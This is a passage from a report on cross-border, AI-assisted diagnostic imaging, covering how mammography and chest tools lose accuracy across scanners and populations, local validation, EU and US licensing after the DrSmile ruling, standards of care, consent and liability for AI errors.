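| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
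| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or 8.3% |
| Missed patients | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 10 of 820, or 1.2% | 1 of 892, or 0.1% |

In general, the chance that a positive result is right equals

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

According to *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), studies submitted for approval commonly use a group in which about half the patients have the disease, mainly to keep the studies to a manageable size. At that prevalence, a positive result from the tool in the table would be right 90% of the time. That figure would be much lower in a hospital where the disease is much less common.

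Positive results can be right less often in real screening than in the table. In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, fewer than two women in 1,000 had breast cancer. The AI had a specificity of 93.0%, but only 1.5% of its positive results were right. For the radiologists who read the same mammograms (breast X-rays), the figure was 0.5%, so the AI's low figure came from the rarity of the disease, not a poor tool.

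The last row of the table matters most to the woman in Vienna, whose scan came back unmarked. That result is less reassuring if cancer is more common among people like her. The reason for her scan affects this more than her nationality does. A long-term smoker who is coughing blood is much more likely to have lung cancer than someone scanned after a car accident, wherever the two live. Referral patterns can also change the tool's sensitivity, because a hospital that sees patients late will see larger tumours, which are easier to find.

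### When the machine changes

The clearest example of a threshold that did not work in a new setting comes from breast screening in Grampian, a region of Scotland. A retrospective study published in 2023 tested Mia, a CE-marked tool from the London company Kheiron, on mammograms from April 2016 to March 2019. At Kheiron's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of 45,444 women for further tests, while the screening service recalled about 5%. Mia was still very good at ranking women with cancer above those without, with an AUC of 0.95. Its training had included images from the same manufacturer's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the model used in Grampian.

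Kheiron then used 16,204 of the service's past screens to set new thresholds, and the recall rate fell to 13.0%. The tool's sensitivity for cancers found by screening also fell, from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first human reader caught 86.1% of those cancers and recalled 5.4% of the women, so the recalibrated tool still raised far more false alarms.

The service needed more than one threshold because four of its five mammography units received a software update during the study. The AI did not change, but at a single threshold its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the update to 24–39% after it. The human readers' recall rate hardly changed. The women still came from the same region, and the machines were the same apart from their software.

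Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a similar problem within one Swiss canton. They ran another CE-marked product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the tool flagged 23.5% of the women scanned on Siemens machines and 5.0% of those scanned on Philips machines. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. Different women were scanned on each make of machine, but the gap in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics.

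Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the Philips sensitivity only to 77.1%, and the study suggests that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool. An executive of the manufacturer told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the result. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

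Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, and its performance held up in all five. But when they ran it live at 12 London sites, without letting it influence care, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human readers. The team had set the threshold on images from 2016, and the live test took place in 2023. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

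In the older data, Google's system also recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on an earlier Hologic machine. The Scottish units were also Selenia Dimensions. Tools from two unrelated companies therefore flagged too many women scanned on the same machine model, which suggests the cause lies more in the images than in either tool.

A change of machine harms some tasks more than others. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained research models on retinal photographs taken with Canon cameras in Brazil and tested them on Nikon photographs from the same dataset. The AUC for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, went from 0.940 to 0.946, but for haemorrhage it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, not much better than guessing. The Nikon photographs were also more often of poor quality, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the camera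 itself.

### Why research models fall further

Mia and ProFound AI are commercial products, which their manufacturers can train on images from many hospitals and adjust for a customer. The largest reported drops in performance come from models that academic researchers trained on one public collection of images and never sold. These studies show how a tool can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often approved tools fail.

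Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) moved a retinal model from an Indian collection to a French one (*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*). Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five models on American mammograms and tested them on images from China, India and the UK (*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*).

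| Study | AUC, at home and elsewhere | Sensitivity, at home and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues, NIH to Stanford, one of the two models | 0.857 to 0.824 (average of eight findings) | 42.4% to 0.8% for oedema (fluid in the lungs) |
| Boumeshed and colleagues, India to France | 0.984 to 0.795 | 92.7% to 35.0% |
| Gabbualoy and colleagues, US to three countries | Lower by 0.165 to 0.320 | 31–47% to 11–22%, with specificity held at 95% |

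The chest X-ray failure came mostly from the threshold for flagging a finding. At Stanford the model flagged only one of the 121 X-rays with oedema, although it still generally scored X-rays with oedema higher than those without (AUC above 0.82). Sensitivity rose for other findings. The second model's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue went from 49.5% to 70.0%, so a hospital could not have corrected everything by lowering all the thresholds together.

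The retinal model's specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while its sensitivity fell sharply, which suggests that its scores had drifted downwards, a problem that a lower threshold can correct. But its AUC also dropped, which means it ranked cases less accurately, and changing the threshold does not improve ranking. When the researchers used French labels to reset the cut-offs between grades of disease, agreement with the specialists' grades rose from 0.455 to only 0.583, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.873 on the Indian images. Agreement on the French images fell to 0.326 when the researchers skipped a contrast-enhancing step in preparing the images.

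In the mammography benchmark, the ranking itself failed, and recalibration did little to help. The size of the loss is probably a poor guide to how current products would perform, because country and technology changed together: the American training images were scans of old film, while the Chinese images were digital from the start. But the British images were also film, so the move to digital detectors can't explain the whole loss.

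Results can also change because researchers score the tool against a different reference standard, the diagnoses they treat as correct. The first chest X-ray model's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, over the ten findings that could be compared. The rise probably reflects more accurate labels rather than better performance on Vietnamese patients. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas the NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports, a less accurate method. In the retinal study, the Indian and French collections used different grading protocols, and the researchers could not separate the effect of this difference from a real loss of accuracy.

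### Tools that kept working

The best evidence that a tool can work on a new population comes from prostate cancer. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, trained to grade prostate biopsies on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides, on 339 slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. The models agreed with experienced pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other, with kappa values of 0.801 and 0.799 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Sensitivity for cancer was between 97.1% and 98.9%, and the results were consistent across three makes of slide scanner.

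This result strongly supports the claim that a patient's origin need not matter, but it is weaker evidence that the tools would work in an Iraqi laboratory. The stains on the older slides had faded, so the team prepared new slides from the stored tissue and scanned them at Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish university that developed one of the models. A laboratory in Erbil that used its own slides and scanner might get different results.

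ECG tools have also worked fairly well on new populations. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations of tools that detect a weakly pumping heart. Sensitivity in the three largest was 82% to 85%. A fourth study reported 92%, but its specificity was only 65%, so it seems to have used the same kind of tool at a lower threshold.

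The results for heart attacks were more mixed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean tool on 12,630 emergency patients in Europe. The paper's authors include staff of the tool's manufacturer. The tool's AUC was 0.79 in one group and 0.84 in the other. At the threshold for ruling out a heart attack, it caught about 97.5% of heart attacks, short of the 99% that the researchers considered clinically desirable. It was also poorly calibrated for patients with scores above 20%, overstating their risk.

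One possible reason is that the patients had different kinds of heart attack. About a fifth of the European patients' heart attacks were type 2, in which the heart needs more oxygen than it receives but there is no fresh clot in an artery. In the Korean development data, the share was 5%.

Local adjustment can also make a poorly performing tool useful. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used a later version of Mia on 10,889 women at the same Scottish service, with thresholds based on the service's own data. Radiologists looked again when the tool flagged a woman whom two human readers had cleared, and they found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer, but the team analysed the data in a workspace that the company did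 not control.

### The border is a proxy

In the chest X-ray study, sensitivity for oedema fell between two hospitals in the United States. In Switzerland, the number of women the tool flagged differed fourfold within one canton. Two hospitals in one country can differ as much as two countries, and a border is at best a rough proxy for differences that hospitals can measure directly, such as scanner make, software version and disease prevalence.

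Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890, with averages of 0.928 in Europe, 0.906 in North America and 0.840 elsewhere. They caution against attributing these differences to geography, because three of the four European studies tested tools developed on European data, and the regions also differed in products and study designs. A more useful figure is the range in which they would expect the next study's AUC to fall, 0.731 to 0.960, which means that a hospital in any region could get a mediocre tool or an excellent one.

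Populations do differ in some ways. Gabbualoy and colleagues note that Asian women have denser breasts than white women on average, even after adjustment for age and body mass, and dense tissue hides tumours. But hospitals can measure density on the mammogram itself, which is more informative than the patient's nationality.

Other patient characteristics that affect a tool's performance have nothing to do with nationality. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* reports that a model with an AUC of 0.865 caught only 46.1% of the obstetric patients with weakly pumping hearts. For some tools, a local pregnant woman may be a more unusual patient than a 60-year-old man from another continent. Regulators who accept foreign evidence ask about population differences, but asking only about ethnicity would miss most of the failures described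 here.

### What the woman from Vienna brings with her

In variant (a), the woman travels to Boston and has her scan on the clinic's own machine. Her scan can differ from a local patient's only because of her own characteristics, such as her age, smoking history and any lung scars. If the clinic has checked the tool on its scanners, that check applies to her images. The Iraqi study was similar, since the tissue travelled to Sweden. However, people who cross an ocean for medical advice are often sicker than the clinic's local patients, so a scan the tool leaves unmarked is less reassuring.

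In variant (b), the patient's scan was made on a foreign machine, so the clinic's past experience with the tool may not apply. The radiologist might notice that the image looks unusual, but she can adapt to a smoother picture while the tool's scores shift. In the Scottish study, the update roughly tripled the tool's recall rate but made almost no difference to the human readers.

The images in variant (c) differ just as much from those the tool was developed on, but her doctor in Vienna is better placed than one in Boston to notice a problem. If he uses the tool on many patients scanned on the same machine, he may see that it flags far too many scans or almost none.

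In variant (d), the app's operator may know nothing about the scanner, and the users are probably a mix of worried healthy people and ill people who want a second opinion. Disease prevalence among them is unknown. No clinician sees enough of the results to spot a pattern, and the operator's monitoring can easily miss one because the software is running as designed.

### What local validation requires

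Klontzas and colleagues advise radiologists to test even CE-marked AI tools locally. The hospital first collects past scans that reflect its own machines and patients and that the manufacturer did not use in development. It runs the tool on them and compares the results with the confirmed diagnoses to measure sensitivity and specificity at the supplied threshold. If the tool generally scores scans with the disease above those without it, but the threshold is wrong, the manufacturer can set a new one, which the hospital should then test on scans not used to choose it. If the tool ranks the scans poorly, the hospital needs a different tool.

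Testing a tool on a new population takes a lot of data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres just to choose the thresholds. Cases with disease are scarce, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate precisely. If a tool finds 90 of 100 cancers, its true sensitivity is probably within about six percentage points of 90%, but if it finds nine of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Hospitals also have to wait months or years to learn about cancers that everyone missed.

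A clinic that sees occasional foreign patients can't meet these requirements. In Fowler's survey, American hospitals that wrote second opinions for foreign patients wrote a median of 35 a year, across all countries and diseases. Even if all 35 were for chest CTs from one Austrian scanner, and 10% of the patients had cancer, a clinic with that volume would need almost 29 years to collect 100 cancers.

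The clinic also cannot rely on the tool's output to show when a result is wrong. Many imaging tools can display a heatmap of the areas that influenced a result, which is meant to help a radiologist notice when the result was based on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps helped to identify wrong results at a new hospital, and found that they added almost nothing beyond the model's own confidence. Confidence helped modestly. When they kept only the more confident half of one model's positive results in Hanoi, the share that were wrong fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

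The Vienna hospital is in a much better position to test the tool, since it has thousands of past scans from its own machines and can find out what happened to the patients. It could ask the Boston clinic to run a few hundred of these scans, including many with confirmed cancers, before it sends any new scans. The clinic could also ask the manufacturer for results from the same scanner model and software version.

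Even a service with its own data can struggle to keep such a test up to date. Kheiron recommended a new calibration before the second Scottish study, but the team lacked the time and permissions to do this, so it used the old thresholds. The team also paused all changes to the mammography machines until the study ended. A hospital in Vienna is unlikely to postpone a scanner update for a clinic in Boston that reads a few of its scans.

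## Which country's professional rules bind the clinician?

A doctor who treats a patient in another country may need a licence there as well as at home, depending on where the treatment legally takes place. US states, South Africa and Australia treat it as taking place where the patient is. The EU treats telemedicine as taking place where the provider is established, so a radiologist in Munich can read scans from Vienna under German rules. A radiologist in Boston who reads the same scans can't rely on the EU rule because it doesn't extend to the United States.

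### Licensing where the patient is

Each US state licenses its own doctors, and nearly all states treat remote care as medical practice in the state where the patient is at the time. A radiologist with only a Massachusetts licence generally can't give the official reading of a scan from a hospital in New Hampshire. The American College of Radiology's technical standard for electronic imaging therefore advises radiologists to hold the licences they need at both the sending and receiving sites. A radiologist from Munich would find it much harder to get these licences than one from Boston, because states usually require postgraduate training in North America.

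Most states make an exception for consultations, in which an outside doctor advises a local colleague who remains in charge of the patient. The exceptions vary, and some cover only occasional advice. They fit a single second opinion well but probably don't cover a contract to read a hospital's scans every night.

South Africa's medical regulator, the Health Professions Council, tells foreign practitioners who treat South African patients remotely to register both in their home country and with the council. The law firm Hall & Wilcox writes in *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine* that Australia also requires registration wherever the doctor is, and that Australian privacy and consumer law applies to many overseas telehealth companies.

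These rules give patients a local authority to complain to, which can take away the doctor's right to treat people there. They also discourage small-scale help from abroad, because few radiologists would apply for a foreign licence to write two or three second opinions a year.

### The DrSmile case

The EU's 2011 directive on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare takes the opposite approach for telemedicine, which it treats as provided in the country where the provider is established. Other care normally counts as provided where the patient receives it. It was unclear whether the telemedicine exception applied only to reimbursement or also to professional rules until the EU's Court of Justice settled the point on 11 September 2025 in *Asunto C-115/24* (Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea, 2025), known as the DrSmile case.

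DrSmile is a brand of transparent aligners for straightening teeth. A German company, Urban Technology, promoted them on a website where patients in Austria could book an appointment with a local partner dentist. The dentist took the patient's history, explained the treatment, made a 3D scan of the jaw and did any preparatory work. She then sent the images and a recommendation to a second German company, DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, which held a German licence to run a dental clinic. DZK supplied the aligners and followed the patient's progress through photographs the patient regularly sent through an app. The patient's only contract was with DZK, which paid the dentist.

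The Austrian dental chamber sued one of the partner dentists, whom the judgment calls UJ, arguing that she was helping a foreign company, DZK, to practise dentistry illegally in Austria. DZK had no Austrian licence and could not easily have obtained one, because Austrian law requires every owner of a group dental practice to be a dentist and DZK's owners were not. A court in Klagenfurt refused to ban UJ from this work while the case continued, but an appeal court in Graz imposed the ban. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

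The directive does not define telemedicine, so the Court defined it as care that a provider established in another EU country gives a patient at a distance, exclusively through information and communication technology. The Court read the term narrowly because the rule for telemedicine is an exception. An in-person appointment never qualifies, however much digital equipment the provider uses.

DrSmile's treatment was partly remote and partly in person, and the Austrian judges had asked whether such a treatment counts entirely as telemedicine if the remote part predominates. The Court refused to weigh the parts against each other. It reasoned that each act of care requires its own professional skills and is therefore legally separate, even when several acts serve the same treatment. A single contract for the whole treatment doesn't change this, as *Telemedicine without borders* in the dental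 publication ZWP online also points out. Austrian law therefore governed what UJ did in her practice, and German law governed what DZK did remotely.

The chamber's case also depended on DZK practising in Austria through UJ. EU law lets a country apply some of its professional rules to practitioners who travel there to work temporarily. The Court of Justice held that this power does not extend to telemedicine, because only the service crosses the border. The Court also considered it artificial to attribute UJ's hands-on work to DZK merely because the two had a contract. UJ provided that work herself, with her own Austrian licence.

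On 26 March 2026, Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026), applied the ruling to another partner dentist and lifted the interim ban against him. It did the same in a second case that day, for the same reasons. Both decisions are limited in scope. The chamber had sued under unfair competition law, so the dentists only had to show good arguments for their view that the German companies were acting lawfully. The judges also left open whether the dentists had broken their own duty to practise personally and directly, because the ban the chamber had requested didn't cover that complaint.

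### Arguments for and against the ruling

Law firms that advise health companies have welcomed the ruling. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects more legal certainty for digital health providers, and healthcare lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect providers to reach more patients. The ruling does increase certainty, since a radiologist in Munich can now learn one set of professional rules instead of 27. Access could improve most for patients who need a rare specialist or live where hospitals can't fill night shifts.

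The ruling also protects local practitioners. If the Court had classed the whole aligner treatment as German, UJ would have had to follow German rules on hygiene and liability in her own Austrian practice. The Commission had warned the Court about this outcome, which would have weakened Austria's control over care within its territory.

Critics fear that companies will establish themselves in whichever country has the most lenient rules and serve the rest of the EU from there. Training standards are less likely to fall as a result, because EU law sets minimum requirements for doctors and dentists, including at least four years of training for specialists in diagnostic radiology. Rules on ownership and supervision vary much more between countries. The Austrian ownership rule in the DrSmile case was meant to ensure that dentists own dental practices, but a German company lawfully avoided it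 by working remotely.

"Divided responsibility" describes the patient's difficulty well, but I think it describes the legal result poorly, since each provider has a clear set of rules.

If the aligners damage the patient's teeth, the German clinic can blame the Austrian dentist for a poor scan, and the dentist can blame the clinic for a poor plan. She may then have to complain to a regulator in each country, and neither can examine the whole treatment.

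The Commission's 2022 proposal for a European Health Data Space, a law on sharing medical records, included an article on cross-border telemedicine, but EU legislators left it out of the final text. The Court therefore had to interpret a single sentence from 2011.

### Can a foreign provider advertise?

Some national restrictions still apply after the DrSmile ruling, at least for now. Section 9 of Germany's law on advertising medicines and treatments generally prohibits advertisements for remote treatment. According to Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026), the law makes an exception only if the treatment uses communication media and generally recognised professional standards do not require the doctor to see the patient in person.

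An association used this law to sue the operator of an online platform for consultations with doctors based abroad. The court of first instance dismissed the claim, according to the judgment on Gesetze Bayern (2023), the Bavarian state's legal database. After an appeal in Munich, the case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which on 26 March 2026 asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the freedom to provide services rules out such a law. Case C-265/26 is still pending. The EU court took 19 months to answer the DrSmile reference, and at that pace it would answer this one in late 2027.

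Suppose a doctor's home country accepts a purely remote consultation for a certain complaint, while German standards require a physical examination. Under the DrSmile ruling, the doctor may treat a patient in Germany by her own country's standards. But if the German advertising law stands and German standards decide its exception, nobody may advertise that treatment to the patient, even though it is lawful. This would hardly affect a hospital that sends scans to Munich, because a radiologist can read a CT without meeting the patient. The case matters more to companies that sell remote diagnosis directly to the public, as in variant (d).

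### A scan taken in Vienna and read in Munich

The reasoning in the DrSmile ruling also applies to AI-assisted radiology, although the case concerned neither AI nor radiology. Suppose the Vienna hospital sends the woman's CT to a radiologist in Munich, who reads it with a CE-marked nodule finder. Making the scan and reading it require different skills, much like UJ's jaw scan and DZK's remote planning, so they are probably two services. Austrian rules would then govern the scan and German rules the reading.

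The Court's definition refers to care for a patient, so the hospital could object that the Munich radiologist serves the hospital instead. However, the Court relied on a 2008 Commission communication that describes telemedicine as care in which a professional and a patient, "or two professionals", are in different places. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had drawn on the same communication, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Defining borders in borderless care*. The radiologist's reading also helps diagnose the patient, even if she never hears the radiologist's name.

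*EuGH C‑115/24* (2025), a notice from the Vienna medical chamber (Ärztekammer für Wien) to its members, supports this view of the licence. Doctors who may lawfully practise in their home country do not also have to meet the professional rules of the patient's country for purely remote work. This exemption would not cover the Munich radiologist on a day trip to Vienna to read scans and talk to patients.

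EU safety law, including device approval rules, still applies to the reading, so the tool needs a CE mark whatever licence the radiologist holds.

### When no doctor reads the scan

The directive defines healthcare as a service that a health professional provides to a patient. Its definition of health professionals covers doctors, nurses, dentists and other people with a recognised qualification, but not software. If a server in Munich returned "no nodule found" and nobody checked the result, the reading would probably not count as healthcare, so the directive's telemedicine rule would not apply.

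The EU's E-Commerce Directive could still apply, because its country-of-origin rule covers paid electronic services whether or not a professional provides them. An app company established in Ireland would then follow Irish rules on starting and running its service, even for customers in Austria. The directive does not cover requirements for goods themselves, and it lets a country restrict a particular service to protect public health under certain conditions. Austria could also argue that the company is practising medicine without a doctor. No court has settled how these arguments apply together.

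The software's result might count as healthcare merely because a doctor signs it off. That would be odd, since a radiologist who approves hundreds of scans the software left unmarked, without looking at them, is licensed but provides very little care.

A 2013 EU directive requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, including X-rays and CT scans, and that responsibility includes evaluating the result. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it classes them as normal. A hospital that uses such an autonomous product still needs a practitioner responsible for the results.

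In the aligner cases, the Oberster Gerichtshof accepted that the maker of the aligners was not a healthcare provider in Austria, and so there were good arguments that the rules reserving dentistry for dentists did not apply to it. By analogy, an American company that supplies software to a Vienna doctor in variant (c) is not practising medicine there. The doctor is the provider, and Austrian rules bind her just as they would without the software.

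### Why Boston is different

The DrSmile ruling does not cover the Boston clinic in variant (b). Both directives apply their country-of-origin rule to providers established in an EU country, and a Massachusetts licence doesn't establish the clinic in one. Austrian law therefore decides whether the radiologist may read the scan. Austria's Physicians Act seems to give foreign doctors some scope to advise on an individual case together with an Austrian doctor, but regular readings for a hospital would be harder to justify on that basis.

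| Who reads the scan | Where the patient is | Professional rules | Second licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich radiologist | Vienna | German | No |
| Boston radiologist | Vienna | Massachusetts and possibly Austrian | Perhaps, unless an exception for consultations applies |
| Boston radiologist | Boston, on a visit from Vienna | Massachusetts | No |
| Munich radiologist | Boston | German and Massachusetts | Usually |
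| Vienna doctor with foreign software | Vienna | Austrian | No |
| Software alone | Vienna | Unsettled | There is no clinician to license |

A Boston clinic that wants regular work from Vienna could employ radiologists in Munich or open a company there. It would need German licences and a CE-marked tool, and the radiologists would have to work from the German practice, because a Munich address alone would not make a reading done in Boston count as German.

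### Whose customary practice counts?

A doctor who is licensed to read the scan must also meet the standard of care, which determines how well she must read it. Massachusetts courts compare a specialist with the average qualified member of her specialty. In *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), the state's highest court abandoned the older comparison with doctors in the same locality. German law requires treatment to meet the professional standards generally recognised at the time, and Austrian law holds doctors to the skill their profession normally requires.

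Customary practice can differ between countries even when the tests sound alike, as these do. Suppose the woman has a solid nodule of 5.5 mm and a low risk of cancer. The Fleischner Society is an international group of chest specialists whose advice is widely used in the United States. Its 2017 guideline recommends no routine follow-up for her, while the British Thoracic Society's 2015 guideline recommends another CT after a year. A radiologist could therefore find the nodule, measure it correctly and give advice that is normal in the radiologist's country but recommends too little follow-up by the standards of the patient's.

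The DrSmile ruling gives a fairly clear answer for Munich, because the directive requires telemedicine to follow the quality and safety standards of the provider's country. No such rule applies to Boston. An American radiologist would naturally point to American practice, but a hospital that buys readings for Austrian patients can require Austrian guidelines in the contract, and she would find it hard to defend ignoring a standard she had agreed to follow. This does not settle which country's law a court applies to a claim for damages.

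A missing approval in the patient's country is usually weak evidence that the radiologist was careless. A tool with US clearance is ordinary equipment in Boston, and the lack of a CE mark has no bearing on how carefully she examined the images. It may count for more against whoever arranged the reading, especially if the Vienna hospital knew that the tool needed a CE mark and sent the scan anyway. Even then, the patient would have to show that the breach caused her injury, for example with evidence that a European assessment would have exposed the fault that hid her nodule.

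Evidence about how the radiologist used the tool is likely to be stronger. If the tool's instructions exclude thick CT slices and the Vienna scan had thick slices, she should have noticed the mismatch, whatever approvals the tool had. If they require her to search the images herself, she can't excuse a missed nodule by saying the software did not mark it.

A radiologist can also face criticism for not using AI. Suppose Austrian radiologists routinely used a nodule finder and German ones did not. The Munich radiologist could read the scan without one and still meet the German standard. The Vienna hospital would be more open to criticism, because it could have sent the scan to someone who provided the care Austrian patients normally receive. A court would want evidence of actual practice, though, because the sale of many such tools does not prove that most radiologists use them.

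Following professional custom isn't always a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of that age. Courts have rarely followed this decision, but it shows how a patient might argue that a clinician should have used a cheap and accurate AI check even though it was not yet customary.

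### What the home doctor has to check

A Vienna doctor who receives a radiology report from abroad remains responsible for her own decisions about the patient. She doesn't have to repeat the radiologist's work, since medicine depends on doctors trusting specialists, but she can't rely on a report that conflicts with what she knows. If the patient is coughing blood and has lost weight, for example, she should keep investigating even if the radiologist reports no suspicious nodules.

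The doctor needs no expertise in radiology to check that the report concerns the right patient and date, that a named and licensed radiologist signed it, and that the radiologist received the full set of images. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' 2016 standards for teleradiology in the UK, remote readers should have access to relevant earlier scans and clinical information. If the Boston radiologist never saw last year's CT, she could not have noticed that a nodule had grown.

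The doctor should also find out how AI contributed. A useful report would include the tool's name and version, whether a radiologist also examined the unmarked images, and the guideline behind any follow-up advice. Many reports won't contain all of this, so the doctor may have to ask. Radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on AI in 2024, but it was mainly for those who develop, buy and run the tools. A hospital that buys readings from abroad may depend on AI it never chose or tested.

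When something looks wrong, a second reading is often better than a second scan, because a radiologist in Vienna can examine the existing images without exposing the woman to more radiation. Under EU radiation law, doctors should also look for earlier diagnostic information, where practicable, before they order a new exposure. A new scan makes sense if the first one was incomplete or of poor quality, or if her condition has changed.

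If the two radiologists disagree, the home doctor should tell the patient about the disagreement when it could affect treatment, and record why she followed one opinion. She shouldn't quietly choose the more convenient report. The same applies in variant (a), where the woman brings home a report from Boston, although her Vienna doctor had no part in arranging the scan.

### Consent to a foreign, AI-assisted reading

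In variant (b) the woman may never deal with the Boston clinic, so the Vienna hospital is the natural party to inform her. Data protection law requires the hospital to tell her if it intends to send her personal data outside the EU. It may not need her consent, because it may have another legal basis for the transfer. A general privacy notice could mention the transfer without explaining that an American doctor and an American tool will produce her diagnosis.

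Medical consent law developed mainly around treatments that carry physical risks, and a diagnostic reading carries none itself. Many hospitals therefore do not ask patients to agree to each piece of software. The AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but this duty applies to a separate list of uses, such as emergency triage, and not to medical devices in general, so it does not cover most diagnostic tools. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

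EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. If such a decision uses health data, the law generally requires explicit consent or a basis in law. This rule could apply to a result that closes the woman's case without a doctor's review. It would not apply if a radiologist genuinely reviewed the result, but it might if the radiologist only signed it.

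The hospital has good reason to tell her before the scan leaves Vienna, even where the law doesn't require it. It can explain in two or three sentences where the radiologist works, that the radiologist uses AI, and whether the tool has European approval. If she objects, the hospital can offer a local reading and tell her how much longer it will take.

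## Who can be held responsible for an AI error?

If an AI tool misses a patient's cancer, the patient can argue that someone was careless or that the tool was defective. Claims of carelessness usually target the clinician, clinic or hospital, while defect claims target the manufacturer and the tool's suppliers. The EU is about to make claims about defective software much easier, but the new rules probably won't help the woman in variant (b), because nobody supplied the Boston clinic's tool in the EU. Her best claims are for carelessness, and the Vienna hospital is the easiest defendant to sue.

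### An error is not always a defect

A nodule finder with a sensitivity of 90% misses ten of every 100 nodules even when it works as designed, so one missed nodule doesn't prove that the tool was defective. A patient would need stronger evidence, for example that the tool's sensitivity on the hospital's scanner was far below the figure in its instructions, or that an update had lowered its scores. A missed nodule doesn't prove that the radiologist was careless either, because careful radiologists also miss small nodules.

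The patient must also show that the error harmed her. If the radiologist would have dismissed a mark from the tool as a scar, the tool's failure to make one changed nothing. Even if he would have acted on the mark, earlier treatment might not have cured her.

Courts disagree about whether to compensate a patient when a delay only reduces their chances. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis by nine months and cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have survived ten years even without the delay. French courts can compensate the lost chance itself. Massachusetts courts have been able to do so since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), but that decision covers only medical malpractice. The woman might therefore recover for a lost chance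 from a Boston radiologist but fail with the same argument against the manufacturer.

### The manufacturer under the new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Lawyers had long disputed whether those rules covered software, and the new directive expressly lists it as a product. Software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, according to recital 13 of the adopted text (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The developer counts as the manufacturer and is strictly liable if a defect causes death or injury.

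Information is still not a product under the EU's product liability directive. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A radiologist's report likewise falls outside the directive, even if the software used to help produce it is covered.

The woman must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as both scans and an expert's opinion that the nodule was visible on the first. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include test results for her hospital's scanner model and the score the tool gave her nodule. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

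Next she must prove a defect, meaning that the tool lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a nodule finder is arguably similar. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every possible failure in the instructions, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

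In three situations the court presumes the defect unless the manufacturer disproves it:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
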